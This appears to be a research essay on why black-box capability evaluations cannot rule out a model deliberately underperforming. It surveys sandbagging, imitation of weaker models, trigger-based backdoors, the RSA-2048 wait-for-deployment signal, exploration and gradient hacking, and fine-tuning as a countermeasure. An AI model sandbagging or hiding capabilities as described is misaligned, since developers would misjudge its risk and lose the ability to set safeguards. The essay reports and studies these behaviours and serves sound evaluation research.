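# Why black-box evaluations can only lower-bound the capabilities of a strategic AI agent

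## What a capability score measures

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause grave harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone build a weapon. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) gave an early full account of such tests in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, where they distinguished what a model is able to do from what it is inclined to do. They argued that developers need to know both before deciding whether to continue training a model, whether and how to release it, what to tell outsiders about it and how closely to guard it. As a rule of thumb, they suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that the model itself uses them harmfully.

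Many of these tests are black-box evaluations, in which the evaluator chooses the inputs and sees only the outputs. The evaluator has no access to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its internal activations, or its training. Poor results on such tests need careful interpretation because a model may do badly for reasons that have little to do with its abilities. Interpreting them is harder if the model is a strategic agent, meaning that it chooses how well to perform based on the consequences it expects from its score.

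### A test, a threshold and a decision

A capability score can guide a decision only if someone has set a capability threshold, the score at which the decision would change. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) sets three conditions for a good threshold. There should be reason to think that a model at that level makes the feared harm more likely, experts should be able to agree on whether a result exceeds it, and the evaluators should fix it while they design the test, before they have results. The large developers follow this approach. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member of that industry body has published a framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

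For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes testing the model on hacking challenges pitched at the level of an experienced security professional. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the first version of the set, but did not complete any of the 13 in a newer version from start to finish. Google DeepMind compared these results with an alert threshold and a dangerous level. Reaching the alert threshold means that a model may reach the dangerous level before the next assessment. At the dangerous level, the model would help attackers enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. The company concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold but not the dangerous level, kept its cyber safeguards in place, and judged the model acceptable for deployment.

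The 11 successes show something the model can do, but it is much harder to use the 13 failures to establish that it cannot do something worse.

### Lower bounds and upper bounds

A model's capability on a task is the best performance it would reach under the relevant conditions if it were trying. Conditions matter because a model can do more with good tools and a patient user than without either. A lower bound on capability is a level the model can certainly reach, and an upper bound is a level it certainly cannot exceed.

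If a test is sound, an agent's score *s* cannot exceed its capability *c*. So if *s* is at or above the threshold *T*, then *c* ≥ *T*. If *s* < *T*, the result leaves open whether *c* ≥ *T*, because *c* may lie anywhere from *s* upwards. To conclude that *c* < *T*, the evaluator needs a further premise, that the shortfall *c* − *s* is no larger than some margin *m*, with *s* + *m* < *T*. The dispute over black-box tests is about what could justify a value for *m*.

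Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that a benchmark result is an inference, not a direct measurement, because treating a score as evidence of capability assumes a theory of what capability is. The inference is straightforward when the model succeeds. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) notes that a system that completes a task has conclusively shown that it can. Even then, the result applies only to that task and similar ones, and doesn't establish how far the skill carries over to messier real-world tasks.

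Papers do not all use "upper bound" in the same way, which can mislead readers. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) uses it for the best result an evaluator manages to get from an agent. In the sense defined above, that result is a lower bound, because the model did at least that well and might have done better.

A success can overstate a model's capability for three reasons. The first is luck. ARC Evals, the evaluation group since renamed METR, warns in its guidelines that occasional successes on very hard tasks may be lucky guesses, and treats erratic scores, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on a ten-point scale, as a warning sign. The second is a leaked answer, which the model may have memorised in training or found during the test. When Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, an improved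 filter flagged 11 solutions in one set-up that the model had reached by unintended routes. Anthropic removed the leaks and reran those problems, and the model still got 8 of them right. The third is faulty grading, where the scoring program accepts wrong answers. Evaluators can check for all three, and a success that passes those checks is valid evidence of capability.

Repeated failures can put an upper limit on a model's success rate, but they cannot show that it is zero. If a model's true success rate on a task is *p*, the chance that it fails all of *K* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)^*K*, which drops below 5% once *p* passes roughly 3/*K*. So 128 straight failures put the 95% upper limit on the success rate at about 2.3%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses this calculation to class some tasks as practically out of a model's reach. The limit is much weaker for Google DeepMind's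 13 unsolved challenges. If we treat them as a random draw from challenges of their kind, 13 failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as about one in five.

Evaluators can fix a small sample by drawing more. The more serious problem is that *p* is the success rate under one set of prompts and tools, for a model with one disposition towards the test. If the model is not trying, it will keep failing however many samples the evaluator draws, and the upper limit on *p* will shrink towards zero without providing any information about *c*.

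### Why a model fails a test

A low score may mean that the model can't do the task, or that it had poor prompts or tools. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of one common class of flaw on CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws. Researchers on Project Naptime then gave the same model a new scaffold, the software that supplies a model with tools and feeds back the results of its actions. With it, the model exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. Treating 5% as an upper bound would have understated its first-attempt success rate by a factor of fourteen, though the model was not behaving strategically. Evaluators with little time are especially prone to this error. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock,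 Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that those with under three weeks usually lack the time to build their own scaffolds or repeat tests that went wrong.

Then there is refusal. Developers train their models to turn down harmful requests, and a refusal scores zero just as an inability does. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a biosecurity task that the safeguarded version of an OpenAI model refused outright, while a version without the safeguards set a new high score on it. In another round of tests, SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 refused more than half of a molecular biology test and yet outscored every other model on the questions it did answer. The runner-up, an unreleased model that refused nothing, scored 56.2%. Had the graders counted refusals as wrong answers, Opus 4 could not have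 reached 50%, and the order would have flipped. (The questions it agreed to answer may have been the easier ones, so its lead is less certain than the effect of the scoring rule.)

The last cause is sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's capability on an evaluation. A developer could cause this by tuning a model to fail particular tests, a worry that ARC Evals mentions. The model could also sandbag on its own initiative. Barnett and Thiergart imagine a system that recognises a test of hacking ability and does poorly, so that its developer sets up weaker security than the system's real skill calls for. Such a system could do this without refusing anything, by giving wrong answers that look like ordinary mistakes.

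Evaluators who follow good practice can deal with most of this list. ARC Evals' guidelines advise them to read the failed runs and sort the failures into spurious and real ones. Spurious failures include refusals, crashes, cut-off instructions and giving up with most of the budget unspent. An attentive person without special expertise can spot them, they tend to recur in the same form, and one fix works across nearly all tasks. The evaluator should fix them or count the run as a success. Real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a tricky technical concept, have no obvious fix. Evaluators should try to eliminate these through training or engineering on practice tasks, and count any that remain on the final test as failures. ARC Evals describes this scheme as informed guesswork that it has not tested experimentally.

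Separating real failures from other wrong answers makes sense when a model is trying to answer correctly. But a strategic agent that understood a tricky concept and got it wrong on purpose would be counted among the real failures, as it intended. The evaluator has no sure way to identify the deliberate failure from the transcript, because a model that can predict how a weaker one would answer can give that answer. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) formalizes this argument.

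### Two purposes of elicitation

Elicitation means using prompting, tools or training to bring out a model's full performance. How much is enough depends on whether the evaluator is worried about people or the model itself. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* (Clymer, 2025), a post from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, distinguishes two purposes. Human-bounding elicitation is meant to set an upper bound on what people could get out of a model by modifying it or interacting with it. Generalization-bounding elicitation is meant to set an upper bound on what the model itself might do in deployment, where some input could trigger dangerous behaviour that never appeared in the test.

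In both cases the developer tests with a stand-in for the source of danger, and the stand-in has to be at least as dangerous as what it replaces. For human users the stand-in is a red team, a group of testers who play the attacker, and the developer judges whether it is good enough mostly by comparing labour and skill. Clymer's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors. They probably outnumber the lone-wolf terrorists they stand in for, are probably more skilled, and can read the same published research. So if they fail to get dangerous help from the model, the terrorists will probably fail too. The comparison holds only for a fixed model in a fixed setting, and the developer has to repeat it as methods improve. It is also weaker against stronger opponents. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that evaluators can match a hostile state, and point out that attackers who hold a copy of the weights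 are in nearly the same position as the evaluators. Within those limits, a red team's failure can still support a kind of upper bound, because attackers cannot use a skill they cannot elicit.

No such comparison is available for the model itself, because what it might do in deployment depends on everything it can do, including things no human has learned to elicit. If it deliberately did badly in the test, its score is a poor guide to how it will act later, and hiring more testers would not obviously fix that. The argument about strategic agents concerns generalization-bounding elicitation, which uses test performance to bound what the model itself will do in deployment.

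Clymer defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that produces an upper bound. The developer picks a measure of risk, such as the number of backdoors (hidden ways in) that a model plants in a company's code each month. The developer then builds a similar or easier proxy task, elicits the model's best performance on it, and extrapolates from that to an upper bound on the original measure. A developer needs this upper bound before it can rely on a low score, but a black-box test of a model that may be holding back gives only a lower bound.

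### What an evaluator can see and change

Whether anything can close that gap depends partly on how much access the evaluator has. Charnock and colleagues sort the possibilities into three levels.

| Level | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning; possibly also query earlier versions, a version without training in harmlessness, or the model with its safety filters off |
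| Grey-box | See the probability the model gives to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word); change how the system picks among tokens; train the model further on chosen data; see some internal activations |
| White-box | See and alter all activations; see the gradients, the signals that tell training how to adjust each weight; train the model further towards any objective |

Outside evaluators often get only black-box access. Developers restrict deeper access because it makes it easier to copy a model's design or steal its weights, though Charnock and colleagues think that controlled interfaces and on-site work can reduce the risk. Testing a version of the model without harmlessness training removes most refusals, even though the evaluator still sees only outputs. Token probabilities give more detail than finished answers, because a model that never chooses the right answer may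 still assign it almost as much probability as the answer it chooses.

Further training, or fine-tuning, comes in two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce examples of good performance, called demonstrations, so somebody must already be able to do the task well. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a person or program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. This requires only a reliable way to score attempts, but it can reinforce only what the model has tried.

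To test whether any of these methods uncovers a hidden skill, researchers need a model whose real ability they already know, and nobody knows this for an ordinary frontier model. They therefore build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show some behaviour. The usual one for this purpose is the password-locked model, which performs badly unless its input contains a set string or cue. Researchers can measure what the model does with the password, then apply an elicitation method without it and measure how much of that performance returns.

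## The case that outputs alone can never show a capability is absent

A black-box evaluator sees only a transcript of the questions and the model's answers. To conclude from a transcript full of failures that the model lacks a skill, the evaluator has to rule out that a capable model failed on purpose. According to the imitation argument, this is impossible if the capable model answers exactly as a weaker one would.

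### The imitation argument step by step

One hypothesis is that the model under test is a weak model, *W*, that cannot do the dangerous task. Another is that it is a strong agent, *S*, that can do the task but answers as *W* would.

The evaluator asks a question, reads the answer, uses it to choose the next question, and continues until the budget runs out. After any history of questions and answers, each model has some probability of giving each possible answer to the next question. Suppose that these probabilities are the same for *S* and *W* after every possible history.

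The probability of a whole transcript is then the product of the probabilities of each question and each answer, given what came before. The question probabilities are the same for *S* and *W*, because the evaluator chooses each question from the history and can't see which model is answering. The answer probabilities are the same by supposition. So *S* and *W* are equally likely to produce any given transcript.

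By Bayes' rule, the odds on *S* against *W* after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the transcript under *S* divided by its probability under *W*. Here that ratio is 1, so an evaluator who starts with odds of 1 to 20 ends with odds of 1 to 20, however long the test is. Better statistical methods don't change this, because anything calculated from the transcript has the same distribution under both hypotheses. Neither do trick questions or rewordings, because the supposition already covers every history they could produce. So a low score *s* alone cannot justify any limit on the shortfall *c* − *s* between a model's score and its capability.

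Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a parallel result about alignment, meaning whether a model's aims are the ones its developers intended. On this account, a test can verify a hypothesis about a model only if no rival hypothesis would produce the same distribution of observable results. The proof covers models that react to test-like features, whether by accident or strategically, because the two look alike within the test. To show that such models can exist, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small Llama model, using only ordinary supervised training, to comply perfectly when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when the prompt signalled one less directly.

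### Why successes still count

The argument works in only one direction. *S* can imitate *W* by deliberately giving wrong answers, but *W* can't imitate *S* because it has no way of finding the right ones.

Suppose *W* has a 1% chance of solving each of five hard hacking challenges, and a strong model that is trying has an 80% chance on each. *W* has a one in ten billion chance of solving all five, and the strong model has about a one in three chance. Five successes are therefore more than three billion times as likely from the strong model as from *W*, which would outweigh almost any initial doubt that the tested model has the skill. Once the evaluator has ruled out leaked answers and faulty grading, five successes establish the skill.

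A strong model that was trying would fail all five challenges only about three times in 10,000, so five failures nearly rule out a model that is both strong and trying. But the evaluator can't tell from the failures whether the model is weak or is strong and holding back. If the model has no reason to hide its abilities, a low score can therefore be good evidence that it is weak.

### When the imitation is slightly off

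No real agent would imitate a weaker model perfectly. The usual measure of the mismatch is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two models give to the same set of answers. It is 0 if the models behave identically and 1 if their answers never overlap.

If *S* and *W* differ by at most τ on each question, whatever the history, we can draw their answers in pairs so that they agree as often as possible. They then agree on any one question with probability at least 1 − τ, and on all *n* questions with probability at least (1 − τ)^*n*. The evaluator learns nothing when the two transcripts agree, so the distance between the whole transcripts is at most 1 − (1 − τ)^*n*. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves this for independent draws. The same construction works when questions depend on earlier answers, provided the limit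 τ holds after every history.

Srivastava also derives the error rate of the best possible test. If both hypotheses are equally likely initially and the transcripts are a distance *D* apart, the best test picks the wrong one with probability ½(1 − *D*). With τ = 0.001 and *n* = 100, *D* is at most about 0.095, so even the best test is wrong at least 45% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

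With the same τ, the guaranteed error falls to 18% after 1,000 questions and to 2.5% after 3,000. How close an evaluator can get to those figures depends on the kind of mistake the agent makes. If one answer in a thousand is something *W* could never have produced, τ is 0.001 and about 2,300 questions bring the error down to 5%. If the agent instead chooses option A 50.1% of the time where *W* would choose it 50% of the time, τ is still 0.001, but the evaluator needs about 2.7 million questions to reach the same error.

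Long answers make the agent's job harder because each token is another chance to deviate from *W*. To guarantee τ = 0.001 over an answer of 1,000 tokens, the agent would have to match *W* to within about one part in a million on each token. That standard is hard to meet in tests where a model works on a problem for hours, so the argument is weaker when applied to such tests.

However, the evaluator needs *W*'s probabilities to calculate a likelihood ratio, and *W* is usually hypothetical because nobody has a truly weak version of the model for comparison. The agent also only has to be believable as some weak model, rather than match a particular one. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) mentions a proposal by Dyer and colleagues to build likelihood-ratio tests from sequences of a model's behaviour, and describes it as empirically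 untested.

### What the agent needs

To imitate a weaker system, an agent has to know which questions that system would get wrong and which wrong answers it would give. Small models seem to be bad at this. For *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), researchers told models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to underperform on multiple-choice questions. One Llama model drifted towards option E, rather than working out the right answers and avoiding them. Option E's share of its answers rose by 21.1 percentage points, which anyone who counted the answers would have noticed. The researchers limit their conclusion to models of that size under explicit instructions and allow that frontier models may choose their wrong answers by content. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports that when a team of auditors faced models that other researchers had trained to underperform, it classified all but one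 model incorrectly in the first phase.

To hide a capability, the agent also has to underperform consistently. An evaluator can repeat a question, reword it, or move it to a different setting. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) recommends doing this systematically while varying the signs that someone is watching, because a model should find it hard to underperform to the same degree everywhere. A sudden jump in performance would be strong evidence of sandbagging. The paper cautions that complete assurance will take further research.

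Consistency across runs may be easier than it sounds, because copies of a model share the same weights and can, without communicating, all follow the same rule, such as answering as a model from two years ago would. Consistency across skills is probably harder. An agent that writes excellent software but seems very bad at finding flaws in it looks odd, because the two skills overlap. To avoid suspicion, it might also have to do worse at ordinary programming, which could make people less likely to deploy it.

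Finally, the agent has to know when to hold back. It could try to recognise tests, or it could assume that every situation is a test until it sees very strong evidence otherwise. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, discusses the second policy in *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023). His argument relies on some things being much easier to check than to produce, so an agent can wait for a signal that it can check but that the evaluator cannot fake.

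Hubinger's example comes from Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, and uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. No known method can find those primes in a practical amount of time. Suppose an agent plans to act weak until it sees them. The agent can easily check them by multiplying them together, but an evaluator would have to factor the number to include them in a test. Even an evaluator who knew the agent's plan could not produce the input that would make it stop pretending. If someone finds the factors one day, perhaps with much better computers, an agent that sees them will know that it is not in a test built before the discovery.

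An agent that follows this policy may wait forever for the factors of RSA-2048, and while it waits it does nothing that the weak model wouldn't do. Once the factors are public, evaluators can put them into new tests, so they distinguish deployment from testing only for a short time. An agent with plans of its own would presumably settle for a less certain signal that arrives sooner, such as a long run of real events that no test designer could have staged. That would give evaluators some chance of fooling it. Hubinger claims that a sufficiently cautious model should be better at telling tests from deployment than any evaluator is at disguising tests, but this claim doesn't cover how often such a model would get to act.

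Hubinger argues that when a test involves no training on the task, nothing penalises a wrong answer, so a model that knows it is being evaluated can give whatever answer serves it. To trust the result, the evaluator needs evidence from something other than tests of the same kind that the model is not gaming the test. Hubinger thinks this probably requires believing that the model has no awareness of its situation at all. He thinks it quite likely that future models will pretend to share their developers' aims, and he advises against building tests that involve no training into regulation.

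### Dangerous behaviour that testing rarely triggers

An agent that imitates a weak model throughout a test is an extreme case of a wider problem. Srivastava considers any model that behaves badly only on certain inputs, called triggers, that are rare in testing but common in use. The model need not be strategic. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car whose developer tests it on very few snowy roads but whose buyer drives in snow on nearly every trip.

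The evaluator tries *m* inputs to estimate the deployment risk, which is the average harm per input once the model is in use. A test input is a trigger with probability ε, and an input in deployment is a trigger with probability at least δ. On inputs that are not triggers, the unsafe model behaves exactly like a safe one. *L* is the difference in average harm between triggers and other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

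Srivastava's first theorem is about a passive evaluator, who draws *m* test inputs at random. Whatever method this evaluator uses, the expected error on at least one of the two models is at least (δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)^*m*. The chance that none of the *m* inputs contains a trigger is at least (1 − ε)^*m*, and the transcript then fits the safe and the unsafe model equally well. The two deployment risks differ by at least δ*L*, so an estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint is off by at least δ*L*/2. Since the transcript can't distinguish the models, the estimate is on the wrong side half the time, which gives the factor of a quarter.

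For example, if ε = 1/10,000, *m* = 1,000, δ = 0.5 and *L* = 1, the chance of meeting no trigger is about 0.905 and δ*L*/4 is 0.125, so the error is at least 0.11. An error of that size matters if the model is harmless on all other inputs, because the true risk is then either 0 or at least 0.5. The bound is also conservative: if the unsafe model's risk is exactly 0.5, an exact calculation gives an error of about 0.23, because the best estimate is either 0 or 0.5 and a wrong one is off by the full 0.5.

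More testing would help in this example. The evaluator would meet the first trigger after 10,000 inputs on average, and would have a 95% chance of meeting one within about 30,000. But those figures assume that triggers appear in testing at a steady rate, ε, above zero. If the agent holds back on every test input, ε is zero and no number of inputs is enough.

The second theorem allows the evaluator to be adaptive, choosing each input after seeing the earlier outputs. Srivastava uses a random function to scatter the triggers across all possible inputs, so every input has the same chance ε of being one, however the evaluator chooses it. The expected error in the worst case is then at least (ε*L*/4)(1 − *m*ε). This bound has the same form as the passive one but is far weaker, because its leading factor is ε instead of δ. With the numbers above, it is about 0.00002. Triggers scattered at random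 are, on average, as rare in deployment as in testing, so missing them adds little to the evaluator's expected error. Srivastava acknowledges this, noting that a large gap between testing and deployment requires the deployment side to know something that the evaluator doesn't.

The third theorem supplies such a secret using a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Each input to the model has two parts, and the model misbehaves when the function turns the second part into the first. Someone with the key can take any first part and work out the matching second part, so in deployment every input can be a trigger. An evaluator with realistic computing power but no key has almost no chance of finding one. The theorem also requires that the evaluator cannot run the function forwards, because otherwise they could pick any second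 part, compute the first, and have a working trigger.

The third theorem resembles the RSA-2048 example, but Christiano's agent acts alone and waits for the signal to appear in the world, while Srivastava's model needs someone in deployment who holds the key and sends the triggers. That could be a person who had planted a backdoor in the model. An agent that had decided by itself to underperform would have no obvious partner, so the theorem fits sabotage by people better than strategic underperformance by a model.

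These results also call for caution because the paper is a preprint by a single author and at least one of its extensions contains a mistake. A formula for the adaptive case gives zero where Srivastava says it matches the second theorem. The passive theorem doesn't depend on the faulty step and is simple enough to check by hand. More importantly, all three theorems are about the worst case. Srivastava constructs models that defeat the evaluator and states that ordinary trained models need not behave like them.

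The theorems are also about deployment risk, which depends on how often a model does harm, and not about capability. One part carries over directly. If the safe model is *W*, and the unsafe one is an agent that shows its skill only on triggers, then a test that meets no trigger cannot tell them apart. The figure of 0.11 does not carry over, and nobody should read it as a measure of hidden skill. (A further theorem in the paper deals with evaluators who can probe a model's internals.)

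### Barnett and Thiergart's case against relying on evaluations

Barnett and Thiergart, writing at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reach a similar conclusion on broader grounds. They focus on safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe. These arguments often assume that a model probably can't cause harm with a capability it doesn't show in testing, and that evaluators will see milder precursor capabilities before the dangerous ones arrive. Barnett and Thiergart think neither assumption is justified.

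Against the first, they argue that there is no principled way to tell whether a test has brought out the best a model can do, partly because a model can learn from its prompt while it works. A model that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task might look safe, then learn what it lacks while doing the task.

Most of this applies to a model that isn't hiding anything, so it is a different argument from the one about imitation and is open to a different reply. A developer could measure how much scores have risen in the past as tools and prompts improved, and add a margin of that size. The margin would be rough, and GPT-4 Turbo's gain with a new scaffold suggests it would have to be large, but it would be based on evidence. No such record exists for an agent that chooses its own score. Barnett and Thiergart add deliberate underperformance as a further difficulty, and connect it to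 how little anyone knows about the aims a system develops in training.

They object to the second premise because the gap between a precursor and the dangerous capability may be shorter than the gap between two rounds of testing. The two may also appear together, if both depend on some third factor, or a breakthrough may bypass the expected order. They argue that for systems that might act on their own, even a thorough test at the end of training could come too late, because the developer may lose control of a system during training or internal use. A strategic agent would make these problems worse, since it could hide the precursor as well as the dangerous capability.

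Honeypots, which are staged situations where a model appears to have a chance to do harm unnoticed, also give one-sided evidence. A model that tries to do harm has shown that it is misaligned, but one that doesn't may be well behaved or may have recognised that the situation was staged.

Barnett and Thiergart say that these limits cannot be overcome "within the current paradigm", meaning the practice of measuring capabilities through observed behaviour. The imitation argument doesn't support a claim that broad, because it applies only to evaluators who do nothing but ask questions. An evaluator who first trains the model on the task is still observing behaviour, and Hubinger believes that some tests of this kind will remain trustworthy until models are well beyond human ability. Barnett and Thiergart disagree, at least for skills that humans can't demonstrate.

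Their policy conclusions don't depend on settling that dispute. They want developers to keep running evaluations, but don't want the results to be the main basis for policy or the only trigger for precautions. They think a dangerous result is the latest point at which someone must act, and that waiting for one may itself be dangerous. They ask regulators to explicitly acknowledge the limits of testing and to require other safety measures alongside it. They would give outside auditors the same access that developers have, including fine-tuning and versions of the model without safety training. They also call for more research, continuous monitoring for signs of misalignment, and much stronger security at developers against both human thieves and systems that try to copy themselves out. They admit that they don't have an adequate answer to what would make such systems safe.

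The recommendation most relevant to thresholds is to set conservative red lines. Developers would commit to halting development at a much lower score than they would need if the tests were reliable, and outsiders could verify that they kept the commitment. This is a sensible response to poor elicitation, because a lower threshold leaves room for skill that the tests missed. It is less useful against a strategic agent, which can aim below any threshold it knows or can guess. It might still help a little, because a lower red line means the agent has to appear weaker, and at some point its score would look implausible next to everything else it can do.

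### How much a bare possibility should count

An obvious objection is that the argument so far shows only that a hidden strong agent is possible. People still fly even though an aircraft that passes inspection might have a fault that no inspection could detect. The same objection can be raised against the formal results. Srivastava makes no claim about typical models, and Santos-Grueiro says explicitly that behavioural evaluation remains informative.

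The objection is right about how much a low score can show. Suppose an evaluator starts with some probability that the model is weak, some that it is strong and trying, and some that it is strong and imitating a weak model. The model then fails a long run of tests. The table shows the calculation for two models, using invented starting probabilities. The evaluator had no expectation about the first model but expected the second to be strong, perhaps because its predecessor only just missed the threshold.

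| Hypothesis | First model, before | First model, after | Second model, before | Second model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60% | 92% | 10% | 67% |
| Strong and trying | 35% | about 0% | 85% | about 0% |
| Strong and imitating a weak model | 5% | 8% | 5% | 33% |

For the first model, the chance that it is strong has dropped from 40% to 8%, so the test was well worth running. For the second, the chance is still one in three. The evaluator was equally suspicious of both at the start and saw the same failures from both, but the second model's low score was more surprising, which makes sandbagging a more plausible explanation for it. In both cases the failures made sandbagging more likely, because they ruled out the possibility that the model was strong and trying to succeed.

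The objection is right that the likelihood of sandbagging matters a great deal, but wrong to treat the imitation argument as a claim about that likelihood. The argument shows that the 5% has to come from somewhere other than the test. For an aircraft, engineers can get the corresponding figure from crash records and from knowing how the parts fail, and the aircraft has no incentives that could affect its inspection. A school can take a failed exam at face value because pupils generally want to pass. In a dangerous-capability test, the AI may have the opposite incentive, since a high score can lead to restrictions or retraining.

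Researchers can study whether models respond to that incentive. *Propensities Please* (2026) fine-tuned Kimi K2.6 on invented documents about a test whose high scorers would undergo further training that damaged their abilities, then gave it data-analysis questions presented as part of that test. The experiment tested for a propensity to sandbag, which the paper distinguishes from sandbagging on a particular evaluation. The paper notes that the latter is harder to establish because it requires comparing a score with a capability that may be unknown. Evidence about this propensity could raise or lower the 5%, but it would not show whether a particular low score was genuine.

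There is also no reason to expect the figure to stay the same from one model to the next. The abilities an agent needs to imitate a weaker system, such as a good understanding of weaker systems and an awareness of its own situation, are likely to improve along with its other abilities. A low starting figure that was reasonable for one model may therefore be too low for its successor, which is also the model evaluators would expect to be strong.

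A low score can support a confident claim that a model is below the threshold only if the initial probability of a hidden strong agent is very small. For a developer to be 99% sure, that probability has to be under about 0.6% for the first model in the table and about 0.1% for the second.

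## The case that training a model on the task gives an upper bound

A strong agent that answers exactly like a weak model may still respond differently to training, because its weights contain a skill that the weak model lacks. If a small change to the weights is enough to make the agent use that skill, a little training on the task should make the two models easy to tell apart.

Roger (2025) gives the intuition behind this view in *Eliciting the capabilities of scheming LLMs*. A language model has considerable control over its outputs, and can lie or write in lower case when asked, but it has no such control over gradient descent, the procedure that trains it. For each example, gradient descent calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the probability of the right answer, then moves the weights in the direction that raises it. It does this whatever the model's reasons for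 answering badly, and if those reasons make the right answer less likely, it tends to weaken them.

A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests can withstand a lot of clever prompting, but Roger notes that fine-tuning it on just ten harmful examples makes it comply. Ten examples can hardly teach a model chemistry, so the fine-tuning changes whether the model tries. An evaluator needs only that same change when a model has a skill and is holding it back.

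### Hubinger's ladder

In *When can we trust model evaluations?*, Hubinger ranks tests by what an evaluator has to assume before trusting them.

| Test | What the evaluator needs | What the evaluator must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Questions without training | A set of questions | The model is not gaming the evaluation |
| Reinforcement learning on the task, then a test | A reliable way to score attempts | The model is not exploration hacking, that is, avoiding good attempts so that training never reinforces them |
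| Supervised fine-tuning on examples drawn like the test items, then a test | Demonstrations of the task | The model is not gradient hacking, that is, thinking in ways that steer how training changes its weights |

In Hubinger's example of the reinforcement learning test, the evaluator trains a model in a sandbox to set up cloud-computing clusters that train other models, then measures how often it succeeds. For supervised fine-tuning, the evaluator writes multiple-choice questions about developing biological weapons, splits them at random, trains the model on one part and tests it on the other. This is a form of on-distribution training because the split is random, so nothing about a question shows which part it belongs to. Reinforcement learning lacks this guarantee because the model's own attempts are the training data.

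Supervised fine-tuning needs the weakest assumption, so evaluators would always choose it if they could. But it requires demonstrations, and people can recognise success at many tasks they can't demonstrate. For those tasks, only reinforcement learning is available.

### Tasks that people can check

*The “no sandbagging on checkable tasks” hypothesis* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines the claim that if a model that is not wildly superhuman can do a task, and you can check whether it has done it, then with rare exceptions you can use existing training techniques to get it to do the task. Carlsmith's example, borrowed from Carl Shulman, is a computer that you don't know how to hack, but on which a blue banana will appear only if someone has hacked it. If a model can hack the computer but would hate to, the hypothesis implies that you can probably train it to make the banana appear.

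A task is checkable if you can tell that the model has done it, even if you couldn't do it yourself. This excludes cases where the model could fool you, for example by making you see a banana that isn't there. It also excludes much open-ended work. If nobody can tell which ideas for AI safety research will succeed, training can reward only the ideas that look good. But "you" can be a large team with plenty of time and AI assistants, so the set of checkable tasks may grow as the assistants improve.

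The hypothesis depends on what "can do a task" means. One commenter on Carlsmith's post objected that papers often define a capability as whatever brief fine-tuning brings out, which would make the hypothesis true by definition. Another proposed a test that the hypothesis could fail. Under this test, a model that can't gradient hack counts as capable of a task if it would start doing the task after fine-tuning on at most 1,000 demonstrations, written by a hypothetical team that knows how to do it. The real evaluator, who may have no demonstrations, gets a research and computing budget of perhaps 1% of the cost of the model's original training. The same commenter noted that nobody could spend that much on each of a thousand capabilities.

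Carlsmith is unsure whether the hypothesis is true. One argument for it is that the model already has the knowledge, and a checkable task provides a signal for bringing it out. Shulman thinks it is a mistake to compare the model to people who manage to deceive their supervisors for years, as a communist spy on the Manhattan Project might have done. Such a spy wasn't trying to sabotage the work, and no supervisor could reach into the spy's brain after each accidental bit of help and strengthen whatever had caused it.

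The main argument against the hypothesis is that the model may never succeed during training, leaving no success to reward. If all its attempts at the blue banana fail and you don't know what a successful attack looks like, it's unclear how you would train it towards one. The usual reply is that sandbagging is risky because the model can't be sure what you know. If it fails at something people can demonstrate, they can train it on demonstrations, which may alter the aims it was trying to protect.

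Carlsmith points out that the model *could* still sandbag under this reply, which relies on the model being too uncertain to risk it. A capability bound would then depend on what the model believes about its evaluators, which the evaluators can't easily verify. They would also need to identify the rare exceptions in advance. Carlsmith's weaker hypothesis, which covers only tasks that people can already perform, avoids most of these problems.

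### What demonstrations can prove

For tasks that people can perform, Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* (Shlegeris and Stastny, 2025) argues that fine-tuning a model on demonstrations brings it up to the level of the demonstrations or the level at which it can imitate them, whichever is lower.

Suppose a model is deliberately playing bad chess, and its developer fine-tunes it on grandmasters' moves. Whenever the model gives the grandmaster's move a low probability, training changes the weights to raise it. The sandbagging might disappear entirely, or it might survive in a narrower form because the model comes to treat chess positions like these as a poor opportunity to sandbag, or acquires a reflex to answer chess questions accurately. If the test positions come from the same source as the training positions, the model stops sandbagging on the test in each of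 these cases, so the evaluator doesn't need to know which one happened.

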